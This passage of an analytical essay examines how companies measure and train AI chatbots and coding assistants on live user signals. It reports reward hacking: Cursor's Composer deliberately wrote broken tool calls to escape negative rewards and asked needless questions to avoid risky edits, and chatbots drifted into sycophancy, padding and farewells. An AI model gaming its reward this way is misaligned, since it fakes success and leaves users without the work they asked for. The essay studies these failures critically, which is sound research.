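Each A/B test lasted seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people use the product. If Yᵢ is the share of periods (such as days) in the test during which user i was active, and an arm has n users, then

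breadth = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n

Engagement depth measures how much the active users do. If Sᵢ is user i's total engagement over the week, such as the number of messages sent, then

depth = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / (number of users with Sᵢ > 0)

The table gives the lift from each released version, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, in conversations with the public ("user") and with staff and contractors ("internal").

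| Version | Lift in breadth, % | Lift in depth, % | Win rate, user | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 0.05 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
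| 13 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues' figures show that six of the eight versions improved on both measures. They state that seven did, but breadth fell slightly with version 8. Only four versions had intervals entirely above zero for both measures, but engagement clearly rose over the series. These intervals are more trustworthy than those for the heart experiment because Nie and colleagues calculated them from differences between users.

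Some of the lift comes from images rather than better conversation. Version 9 was the first to offer images on request to the public, and in a separate test this feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did. Version 10 began adding images that users hadn't requested.

### Why engagement depth can mislead

The new version can change which users engage, so the users who engage may differ between the two arms despite randomisation. Depth counts only those users, so it can rise or fall when the new version drives some people away, even if everyone who stays chats just as they would have with the old version.

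Suppose each arm has 1,000 users. In the control arm, 200 of them chat and send 4,000 messages, or 20 each. The new version puts off 40 casual users who would have sent five messages each, and everyone else behaves as before. The remaining 160 people send 3,800 messages, or 23.75 each. Depth has risen by 19%, but the company has lost a fifth of its active users and 5% of its messages.

*Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) splits this kind of difference into two parts. Let S₁ and S₀ be what a person would send with the new and old versions, and let A₁ and A₀ mark whether that person would engage with each. Then

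E[S₁ | A₁ = 1] − E[S₀ | A₀ = 1] = (E[S₁ | A₁ = 1] − E[S₀ | A₁ = 1]) + (E[S₀ | A₁ = 1] − E[S₀ | A₀ = 1])

The first bracket is the effect on the people who engage with the new version. The second is selection bias, which is how much the two groups would have differed if both had used the old version. In the example, the first bracket is zero and the second is 3.75 messages.

One typical way researchers distort their own experiments is to select a subset of people by something the treatment could have affected (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018, *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*). Companies also do this by accident. Dmitriev and colleagues report a test in which MSN links opened in a new browser tab, after which the home page appeared to load 8.3% more slowly. The page was no slower, but users no longer had to press the back button to return to it, so the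 average no longer included the fast reloads that pressing the button had triggered.

The bias can also hide an improvement, because a better version may attract people who send only a message or two and lower the average. This is one reason to think version 11's gain in depth was real. Its breadth rose by 4.5%. If the number of active users rose by the same proportion and existing users sent as many messages as before, the newcomers would have had to send about five times as many messages as the average user to raise depth by 18.2%. The smaller changes in depth, including version 12's fall of 2.9%, are harder to interpret.

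If statisticians assume that the new version stops nobody from engaging, they can calculate limits for its effect on people who would engage with either version. These limits may be too wide to be useful. In an example in *Logs with zeros?* (2022), the limits for a programme that raised working hours included both no effect on people who would have worked anyway and an increase of 28 log points, or about 32%. A simpler option for Meta is to divide total messages by the number of people assigned to the arm. In the example above, that figure falls from 4.0 to 3.8 messages per user, which correctly shows a loss.

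### The version that beat the reward model

Version 12 had a reward-model win rate of 70.7% on user traffic, the highest of any release, but breadth did not change and depth fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot into styles of reply that the reward model could not score reliably. They point to the win rate on internal traffic, which dropped to 43.7%, when a real improvement should have shown up on both kinds of traffic.

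They responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The published figures give this rule little support. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest lift in breadth of any version. Its win rate was 64.0% according to a second reward model, which compares two replies directly. Version 11 was also over the limit and did well. The gap in win rate between the two kinds of traffic distinguishes version 12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with 11 for version 14, but one failure is not enough to establish a rule.

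Across the eight releases, win rates on user traffic correlate at about 0.50 with lifts in breadth and 0.11 with lifts in depth. With so few versions, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero, but both are far below the 0.95 in the heart experiment. In that experiment, Meta used a reward model trained on hearts to predict hearts, and it had not trained the chatbots to score well on that model. For the eight releases, it used a reward model trained on annotators' opinions to predict a week of behaviour, and the chatbots had been trained to score well. A high correlation on past models may not last once a company starts training new ones to raise the score.

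Without the live test, Meta would probably have judged version 12 a success. The test worked because its metric was separate from the reward used in training, unlike the thumbs votes in OpenAI's April test.

### Four biases in thumbs and continuation signals

Nie and colleagues also considered training the characters directly on users' reactions. In a small study, predictions of thumbs-up votes and of continued conversation agreed well with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. The researchers still decided against using these predictions as a direct reward because they found four biases a chatbot could exploit.

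- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A model trained on thumbs therefore prefers long answers to questions.
- Users tend to vote at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model can score well by recognising the topic without judging the reply.
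- The reward models relied too heavily on signs of the user's mood or satisfaction in earlier turns, and too little on the quality of the last reply.

The first two match what happened when Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, which then asked fewer questions and said goodbye too often. Training on the signal for continued conversation would presumably have the opposite effect, since people have little reason to reply to a farewell. A company could get a chatbot that cuts conversations short or one that drags them out, depending on which signal it rewards, and neither signal would measure whether users had finished what they came to do.

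Cleaning up the reward model may not be enough to prevent such habits. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and began cleaning the training prompts as well.

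### The case for optimising engagement

Nie and colleagues defend engagement as the right target for this product. A character that someone created for fun can't be tested against correct answers the way a general assistant can be tested on mathematics or facts. If people choose to spend time talking to it, that is at least some evidence that it entertains them. The argument is stronger here than it would be for ChatGPT, which many people consult for medical or legal information.

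Some changes in the series also improved performance by any reasonable standard. Earlier versions often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. Between versions 13 and 14, the share of replies in the user's language rose from 62% to 83% for Hindi, from 45% to 90% for Hindi in Roman letters, and from 58% to 92% for Spanish. Version 14 also had the largest lift in breadth. Nie and colleagues did not test the language fix separately, but it would be a natural reason for people to come back.

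They also report that characters became better at following instructions, which matters a lot when users write the characters' personalities themselves. In chats where testers mildly challenged the characters, violations of the character's description fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of prompts, the fall was smaller, from about 27% to 16% by version 15. Scores on a standard test of instruction-following rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, all before the public launch. The original Llama model had scored 87.5%, so Meta was mostly recovering ability that its own early training had removed.

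The losses on other benchmarks were larger. Version 7, the last before the launch, scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the original model. On a set of short programming tasks it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. By version 14 the mathematics score had partly recovered to 58.7%, but the programming score had fallen to 55.8%. The general knowledge score fell from 83.6% to 79.5% in version 7 and later recovered fully. These losses may not matter much to users, since few people ask a fictional character to write software. They also can't be attributed to live engagement data, because most of them appeared before the launch and Meta published no version trained on the same conversations without the goal of engagement.

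Han and colleagues also favor hearts because they come from the people the product is for, whereas expert annotators follow guidelines that the company wrote and may not share ordinary users' priorities. The researchers acknowledge that a heart is only a proxy for satisfaction, but argue that a company can balance it against helpfulness and safety by adjusting the weight given to each. The moderate version partly supports this, because its helpfulness score fell only slightly. But the balance depends on how good the other reward models are, and adjusting the weights can't protect a quality that none of them measures.

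### What Meta did not measure

Neither team had people grade the accuracy of answers in its live tests. In the heart experiment, Han and colleagues measured helpfulness and safety offline, on fixed prompts, so the results don't show whether users who left more hearts got better or worse help. They also didn't report retention in the live test, although they chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. They list retention and trust as signals to explore in future work.

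Neither report measures sycophancy, even though Han and colleagues found the largest lifts in relationship support and companionship, where answers are hardest for users to check. Companies that train coding assistants on live signals have an easier task because they can see whether a programmer keeps the code.

If each version replaced the one before and every lift lasted, the eight releases together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. Seven-day tests are too short to show whether the lifts lasted. Meta's overall engagement did grow over the period, but Nie and colleagues note that the growth was not entirely due to the models. They name well-being as one of the purposes of Meta's characters but report no measure of it, so the rise in engagement could mean that people were enjoying themselves more or that lonely users were spending less time with friends.

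Meta could have tested the later versions' combined effect on engagement directly by keeping a small random group of users on version 7 throughout, then comparing them with everyone else at the end. A short survey of both groups about loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people would have shown whether the extra messages harmed users.

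## Coding assistants and the signals users leave in their code

The most direct feedback on an AI product is whether users keep the work it produces, and coding assistants give companies plenty of this feedback. When a programmer accepts an assistant's code, the company can check minutes or days later whether it is still in the project. But kept code isn't always correct, and every common measure of kept code can rise without the code getting better.

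### From a suggestion to working code

Software teams usually prepare a change separately and then merge it into the project's shared code. The table lists signals from AI-written code in the order they arise in this process, starting with the one that measures performance least directly.

| Signal | What has happened | How it can rise without better code |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The assistant displayed a suggestion | The assistant interrupts more often |
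| Accepted | The programmer inserted it | Suggestions become shorter and more obvious |
| Retained | The code is still there after a delay | The assistant adds harmless padding, or programmers check less |
| Merged | The team added it to the shared code | Reviewers become less strict |
| Still working later | Nobody has had to fix or remove it | The code is in a part of the program that few people use |

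According to GitHub's 2025 post *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. It then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to predict and nearly always welcome, but it saves only one keystroke.

GitHub added a second target, the number of characters that programmers accept and then keep. This creates the opposite incentive, to write more. An early model trained with reinforcement learning produced longer completions by adding too many comments. The computer ignores comments, so they can't break the program, and programmers have little reason to delete them. Like the goodbyes from Meta's chatbot, the comments were easy to produce and correlated with a high score. GitHub then penalised unnecessary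 comments.

Acceptance rate can also rise because the assistant suggests less. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on users' decisions in 2025. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

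0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before. The improvement was real, because they had fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, but it wasn't 28% more useful code.

Acceptance also depends on who is using the tool. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers and projects that had accepted more in the past. An A/B test accounts for this by assigning users at random, but a comparison of acceptance rates between two rival products does not, because each product has its own customers.

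### Cursor's live training of Composer

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands, on its users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with it, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs offline tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from its own engineers' sessions. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version to users.

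The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Speed matters because this kind of training works best on data from the model being trained. But ordinary A/B tests last at least several days, so Cursor has to use the offline tests to decide whether to release each version.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no sample sizes, confidence intervals or baseline rates, and did not say how long an edit had to last to count as persisting.

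*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor measures user feedback in its A/B tests. "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. A language model also reads each user's reply to judge whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature counts as satisfied, unlike one who pastes in an error report.

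The improvements in both persistence and satisfaction are encouraging, but they aren't independent confirmations. Faster responses alone might have made people complain less. If Cursor also used these two signals as training rewards, the test had the same weakness as OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update.

A Keep Rate can also rise if the agent attempts less. Suppose it makes 60 easy edits and 40 hard ones, and users keep 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 74 of the 100. If the agent stops attempting seven of the hard edits, users keep an average of 70.5 of the remaining 93, or 75.8%. That is a relative lift of 2.4%, slightly more than Cursor reported, though the agent has done less useful work. Cursor's results don't include the number of edits in each arm, which would show whether this happened.

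### Broken commands and unnecessary questions

Composer did learn to avoid hard work during training, in two different ways. Both came from gaps in how Cursor scored it.

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format that Cursor's software carries out. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately writing an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

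Broken calls can become more common even if training doesn't reward them. Suppose success scores +1 and failure scores −1, and the model can solve a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then scores −0.6 on average, and training makes the failed attempts less likely. Broken calls aren't penalized because Cursor has removed them from the data, so they make up a growing share of what the model does. The hardest tasks also disappear from the training data, which makes the average score look better and deprives the model of the practice it most needs.

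Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company noticed the problem. Cursor's routine monitoring may have caught it, since Heule and Katz describe alerts that go off when a model's tool error rate rises well above its usual level.

In the other hack, Composer learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its score, but it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The habit was harder to recognise because Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so any single question might have been sensible.

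Tab's reward also doesn't penalise the model for doing nothing, but it favours making a suggestion once the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Composer's incentive to do nothing never reversed, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk of the reward function, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Staff saw the fall in their monitoring data and changed the reward function, after which the editing rate stabilised. Cursor hasn't published the new formula.

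### Whether real users make hacks easier to catch

Cursor concedes that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argues that the hacking is more likely to be noticed. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving", and each attempted hack reveals a problem to fix.

The two hacks support only part of this argument. People who asked for code and got a failed command or another question were presumably annoyed, but the hacks worked because that annoyance didn't lower the reward. Staff caught the habit of asking questions because a number they tracked outside the reward fell sharply, and they could have tracked the same number in a simulation. Cursor's argument also assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", which isn't true when a model hacks the reward.

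Feedback from live users helps detect visible, common failures but is much less useful for finding hidden defects. Suppose an agent builds a login page that works but lets an attacker read the customer database. The programmer logs in successfully, keeps the code and asks for the next feature. This would count as a success under both the Keep Rate and the reading of the user's reply, and no monitored rate would change. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a flaw like this might not surface for months.

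When the bug detector SWE-check reports nothing, its user can't tell whether the code is clean or the tool has missed something. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) wanted the detector to be quick as well as accurate, so they measured how long early testers waited before switching away. They used these times to set a penalty for slow responses, which rose with the share of people who would already have left. When they trained the model for accuracy and speed together from the start, it tended to become very fast but shallow, and it missed real bugs.

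The team could see this because each training task came from a real code change whose bugs programmers had later found and fixed. Waiting times alone would have favoured the shallow model. To fix the problem, the team trained for accuracy first and added the penalty for delay in a shorter second phase. At first, the model became faster with little loss of accuracy, but then its accuracy began to fall more noticeably, and the team had to choose where to stop.

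### GitHub Copilot's scorecard

Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (November 2026) is the fullest public account of A/B testing for a coding assistant. Copilot had used separate models to complete the line being typed, suggest nearby edits and suggest edits further away. Microsoft replaced them with a single model in two phases, testing 24 candidates on users of its VS Code editor. Most tests lasted at least a week.

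The team chose its target metrics before each test. In the first phase, these were speed and the length of the model's output. The guardrails were accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions; accepted and retained characters (ARC); and the share of people who accepted suggestions on at least two days. A candidate had to improve its targets without a statistically significant loss on any guardrail, and also had to satisfy staff who tried it.

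ARC measures how much suggested text people keep. If Cᵢ is the number of characters that user i accepted and had not reverted after a set delay, and an arm has n users, then

ARC = [min(C₁, 35,000) + … + min(Cₙ, 35,000)] / n

The cap of 35,000 stops a few very heavy users from dominating the average. Microsoft calculates ARC at 30 seconds and at 5 minutes, so the metric detects suggestions that people accept and quickly undo, but not bugs that take a day to appear.

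In the second phase, Microsoft tested the final model twice against the existing system. The first test changed only the model. The second also changed how the editor requested and displayed suggestions. The table gives the change in each metric, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Metric | New model only, % | New model and editor changes, % |
|---|---|---|
| Shown suggestions | +7.7 (0.9 to 14.6) | +4.8 (−1.4 to 11.0) |
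| Accepted suggestions | +2.9 (−4.6 to 10.4) | +4.4 (−3.0 to 11.8) |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2 (0.04 to 24.4) | −10.1 (−19.9 to −0.2) |
| ARC at 30 seconds | −13.3 (−20.7 to −5.8) | −3.3 (−8.9 to 2.4) |
| ARC at 5 minutes | −11.6 (−19.4 to −3.7) | −2.4 (−8.4 to 3.6) |
| Time to display | −10.8 (−12.4 to −9.2) | −11.0 (−12.1 to −9.9) |

On its own, the new model was faster, and people accepted about as many suggestions as before, perhaps slightly more. But the number of characters they kept (ARC) fell by 13%. A team that looked only at speed and acceptance would have released the model. The fall in ARC could mean that the suggestions were worse or just shorter, because ARC counts characters, not the share of accepted text that survives.

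How the editor displays suggestions also had large effects. With the model unchanged, a rule that stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22.4%. In another test, switching off a feature that reveals text as it arrives reduced accepted suggestions by 10.2%. ARC at 30 seconds fell by 1.3%, with an interval from −6.8% to +4.2%. Seeing text sooner seems to make people accept more suggestions, but the test doesn't clearly show that they keep more code.

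Microsoft did not adjust its significance tests for the number of metrics or candidates. If the 12 metrics on each scorecard were independent, a candidate that changed nothing would have a 46% chance of showing at least one significant difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 12, which gives 0.0042. At that threshold, the gains in speed are still significant, but the 10% fall in dismissals, one of the paper's main results, is not (p = 0.045). The drops in ARC in the model-only test would also be significant (p = 0.0005 and 0.0038).

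For guardrails, though, the correction would make harm harder to detect, because it makes the threshold stricter. Even an ordinary threshold can miss harm. In the test of the model released after the first phase, dismissals rose by 16%, with an interval from −3% to +35%. This counted as no significant regression, even though a rise of a third was still plausible. The later 10% fall is relative to that system, so it doesn't show that people dismiss fewer suggestions than before the project began.

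In one round, two candidate models met every numerical criterion for release, but staff who used them found duplicated code, too many suggestions and text in the wrong place. For example, a model might correctly write a new password field but insert it on the wrong side of the email field. The team held the candidates back and turned the failures into a 19-case test for later models. OpenAI, by contrast, had released its April 2025 update despite staff's reservations.

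Microsoft also compared its candidates' live results with their scores on programming problems that software could check automatically. Scores on the multi-line problems correlated only weakly with ARC, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.36. Each correlation is based on about ten experiments, so it would have to exceed roughly 0.65 to be statistically significant. The data offer little evidence of a useful relationship between correct code and retained code, but they can't rule one out.

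### Whether kept code is good code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of public projects, collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to share them. Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. The share was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% in sessions where the developer wrote more of it.

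Vibe coders kept more of the agent's code, but their commits also introduced more vulnerabilities. An automated security scanner found 0.47 per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 when developers and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when developers wrote everything. Baumann and colleagues suggest that vibe coders may keep more code because they check it less. If so, an assistant that encouraged people to stop reading its code would raise its Keep Rate and make their code less secure.

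The comparison isn't randomised, and people may vibe-code different kinds of projects. Vibe coders objected to the agent's work about as often as other developers did, after about 46% of prompts, but they may have objected only to the faults they could see.

Merged code gives a longer record. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. By the end, 75.8% of agent-written lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human-written lines, but the agents' lines were newer on average and had had less time to change. After adjusting for age and differences between projects, Xia and Miller found no clear difference in how quickly the two kinds of code changed. However, programmers changed agents' lines to fix bugs at a 49% higher rate, with an interval from 5% to 112%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered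 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

Code can therefore last equally well overall and still need more repairs. Agents' code was less likely to change for other reasons, such as formatting, and a Keep Rate doesn't distinguish between reasons. Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review, which is a reason to doubt that merging indicates quality when nobody reviews the code.

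Programmers also change good code, for example to add a feature, so *Will It Survive?* (2026), by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, treats a change as neutral rather than as evidence of a defect. The study covered 215 projects and found that agents' code lasted longer than people's when every merged contribution counted equally, but not clearly longer when every line did. The paper explains the difference with an imaginary project that receives 100 contributions. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the others add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but only 1% of the contributions. A company that calculates a Keep Rate must also choose whether to count lines or contributions, and that choice could reverse the result of an A/B test.

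The same researchers later tried 88 ways of analysing the code's survival in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that code from Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision, changed sooner than people's code. Only three did when the analysis allowed for similarities among lines in the same project. Meta's heart experiment had the same clustering problem. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of repairs on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. The 49% figure is therefore less certain than its interval suggests.

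Reverts, in which a team undoes a merged change, are less ambiguous. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged contributions for 90 days. Teams reverted contributions from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as those from people, and contributions from Devin about 1.3 times as often. The agents may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so this isn't a fair ranking of their ability. Relative to their size, both agents' contributions had about as many follow-up changes as people's, so a company that counted only those changes would have missed the difference in reverts.

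## What recorded thumbs and votes show

Most chatbot conversations leave no code for a company to check later, so users' votes and comments are often its best evidence of what they thought. Researchers have studied large collections of both, from ordinary chatbot use and from Arena, a public voting website. These records show what people reward, but it is much harder to tell why they voted as they did.

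### Who votes

Few users choose to vote, and Anthropic expects those who do to rate mainly the exchanges they found very helpful or very bad.

A thumbs-up rate therefore depends on who votes as well as on how many users are satisfied. Suppose satisfied users who vote always give a thumbs-up and dissatisfied ones always give a thumbs-down. If s is the share of users who are satisfied, and v₁ and v₀ are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who vote, then

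thumbs-up rate = s·v₁ / [s·v₁ + (1 − s)·v₀]

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 563,612 rated Claude.ai interactions, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to vote, 79.8% of users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to vote, the true share was about 92%, and if satisfied users were three times as likely, it was about 57%.

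The thumbs-up rate on Claude.ai rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. With nearly 43,000 rated interactions from each month, chance can't explain the rise. Claude may well have improved, since Anthropic released new models during the year. But the rate would have risen just as much with no change in satisfaction if v₁/v₀ had grown by about 65%. Because Sharma and colleagues drew about the same number of interactions from each month, their totals don't show whether voting became more common.

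Software development also made up a declining share of the votes. A change like this can raise the overall share of positive votes by itself. If 70% of votes on coding and 90% of votes on personal advice are positive, the overall share is 78% when coding gets 60% of the votes and 82% when it gets 40%.

An A/B test makes the users in each arm comparable, but the ones who vote may still differ. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied in both arms. In the control arm, satisfied and dissatisfied users each vote at a rate of 2%, so the thumbs-up rate is 80%. If the new version leads half of the dissatisfied users who would have voted to close the app instead, the thumbs-up rate in the test arm rises to 89%. Comparing votes per user can reveal the problem, since the control arm has 20 votes per 1,000 users and the test arm has 18. But equal vote rates wouldn't rule it out, because extra votes from satisfied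 users could offset the missing ones.

Users who write praise can also be an unusual group. Liu and colleagues compared messages that led to praise with randomly chosen messages in two collections of chat logs, and in both, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When they read examples, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests. In the LMSYS collection, which comes from people testing models on Arena, many of the users who gave praise were trying to get a model to break its safety rules. In the other collection, WildChat, praise more often followed clear and demanding requests. Training a model to earn praise could therefore teach it to comply with harmful requests or to do difficult work well, depending on whose praise is collected.

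### Ratings of conversations that could mislead users

Sharma and colleagues studied how often a conversation with Claude could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and how users rated such conversations. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" and divide it into three kinds.

- Reality distortion potential arises when Claude confirms a doubtful belief or fails to challenge it.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when a user leaves it to Claude to decide what is right or wrong.
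- Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, for example by letting Claude write messages to a partner.

To estimate how common these are, the researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade, although that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

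They then graded the rated interactions in the same way. The table shows how often severe cases occurred in the December sample, as reported by Anthropic, and compares thumbs-up rates in the rated interactions with the overall rate of 79.8%.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate when the user seemed to have been affected |
|---|---|---|---|
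| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of every kind more favourably than average. Ratings were low, however, when there were signs that Claude had actually influenced a user's value judgments or actions. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But these cases were identified partly by such expressions of regret, so the low ratings aren't surprising. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them and continued to rate the conversations well.

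These comparisons don't establish that distortion made users like the answers, because nobody randomly gave some users a more careful answer to the same question. The grading also took account of the user's attitude. One example of a severe case is a user who tells Claude, "I only trust your ethical guidance." That user already thinks highly of Claude and might have given a more careful answer a thumbs-up too.

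Timing may also account for some of the difference. Both the thumbs-up rate and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the period, so the flagged conversations came disproportionately from months with high ratings. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, but they compared the flagged conversations with a single average for the whole period. No month's thumbs-up rate exceeded 83.7%, so timing alone could account for at most 3.9 points of the difference.

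The same problem weakens another of their findings. In months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, a larger share of those conversations had disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation for software development was −0.92. But any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate users' preferences from changes in who uses Claude or who rates it.

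The researchers also measured mainly the potential for harm. In the December sample, they found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted or that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. The true rates could be higher, because many people who act on bad advice never return to the chat to report it. But some conversations with disempowerment potential may have served the user well. In one test conversation the researchers invented, a tired user with a deadline who hasn't eaten asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their situation best. The researchers classed the first as disempowering, though many people in that position would find it more helpful.

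That conversation came from a test of whether Anthropic's training would encourage disempowering answers. The researchers had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, then used a preference model to select among them. The model had been trained on judgements of which answers are helpful, honest and harmless. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed how often they were disempowering. The preference model therefore did not strongly favour such answers, as thumbs votes had seemed to, but it didn't protect against them either. The researchers did not test a model trained only on thumbs.

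Whatever the reason for the high ratings, a company that tracked only its thumbs-up rate would have missed these conversations and would have to look for the behaviour directly. Anthropic later analysed conversations from March and April 2026 and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice.

### Whether written complaints are useful

A complaint such as "you forgot to label the y-axis" contains far more information than a thumbs-down. Researchers disagree about whether companies can use such complaints to improve their models.

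Liu and colleagues, who had mixed results when they trained a model on complaints, also tested whether complaints led to better individual answers. They took answers that users had complained about in the LMSYS logs and had a stronger model write two replacements for each, one that took account of the complaint and one that answered the original question afresh. A reward model scored the complaint-based replacement higher only 19% of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, that figure rose to 48%, still just under half.

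In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the automatic judges were at fault. They took good answers to 500 difficult prompts, inserted errors such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential step, and wrote complaints that explained how to fix the errors. They also collected 1,000 real complaints from chat logs. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each answer with and without the complaint.

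A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision addressed the complaint. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column below covers only cases where the revision based on the complaint fixed the fault and the other did not.

| Revising model and type of fault | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge chose the fixed answer |
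|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, inserted faults | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Smaller model, inserted faults | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Complaints helped both models, but the judge often failed to choose the corrected answer. It could also declare a tie, so 34% doesn't mean it preferred the faulty answer in the other 66% of cases. Still, a judge that could recognise the correction should have chosen it nearly every time. Revisions made without a complaint changed the style more, which seems to have swayed the judge. Models were also worse at judging faults they couldn't fix by themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for faults it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time for those it could fix only with the complaint.

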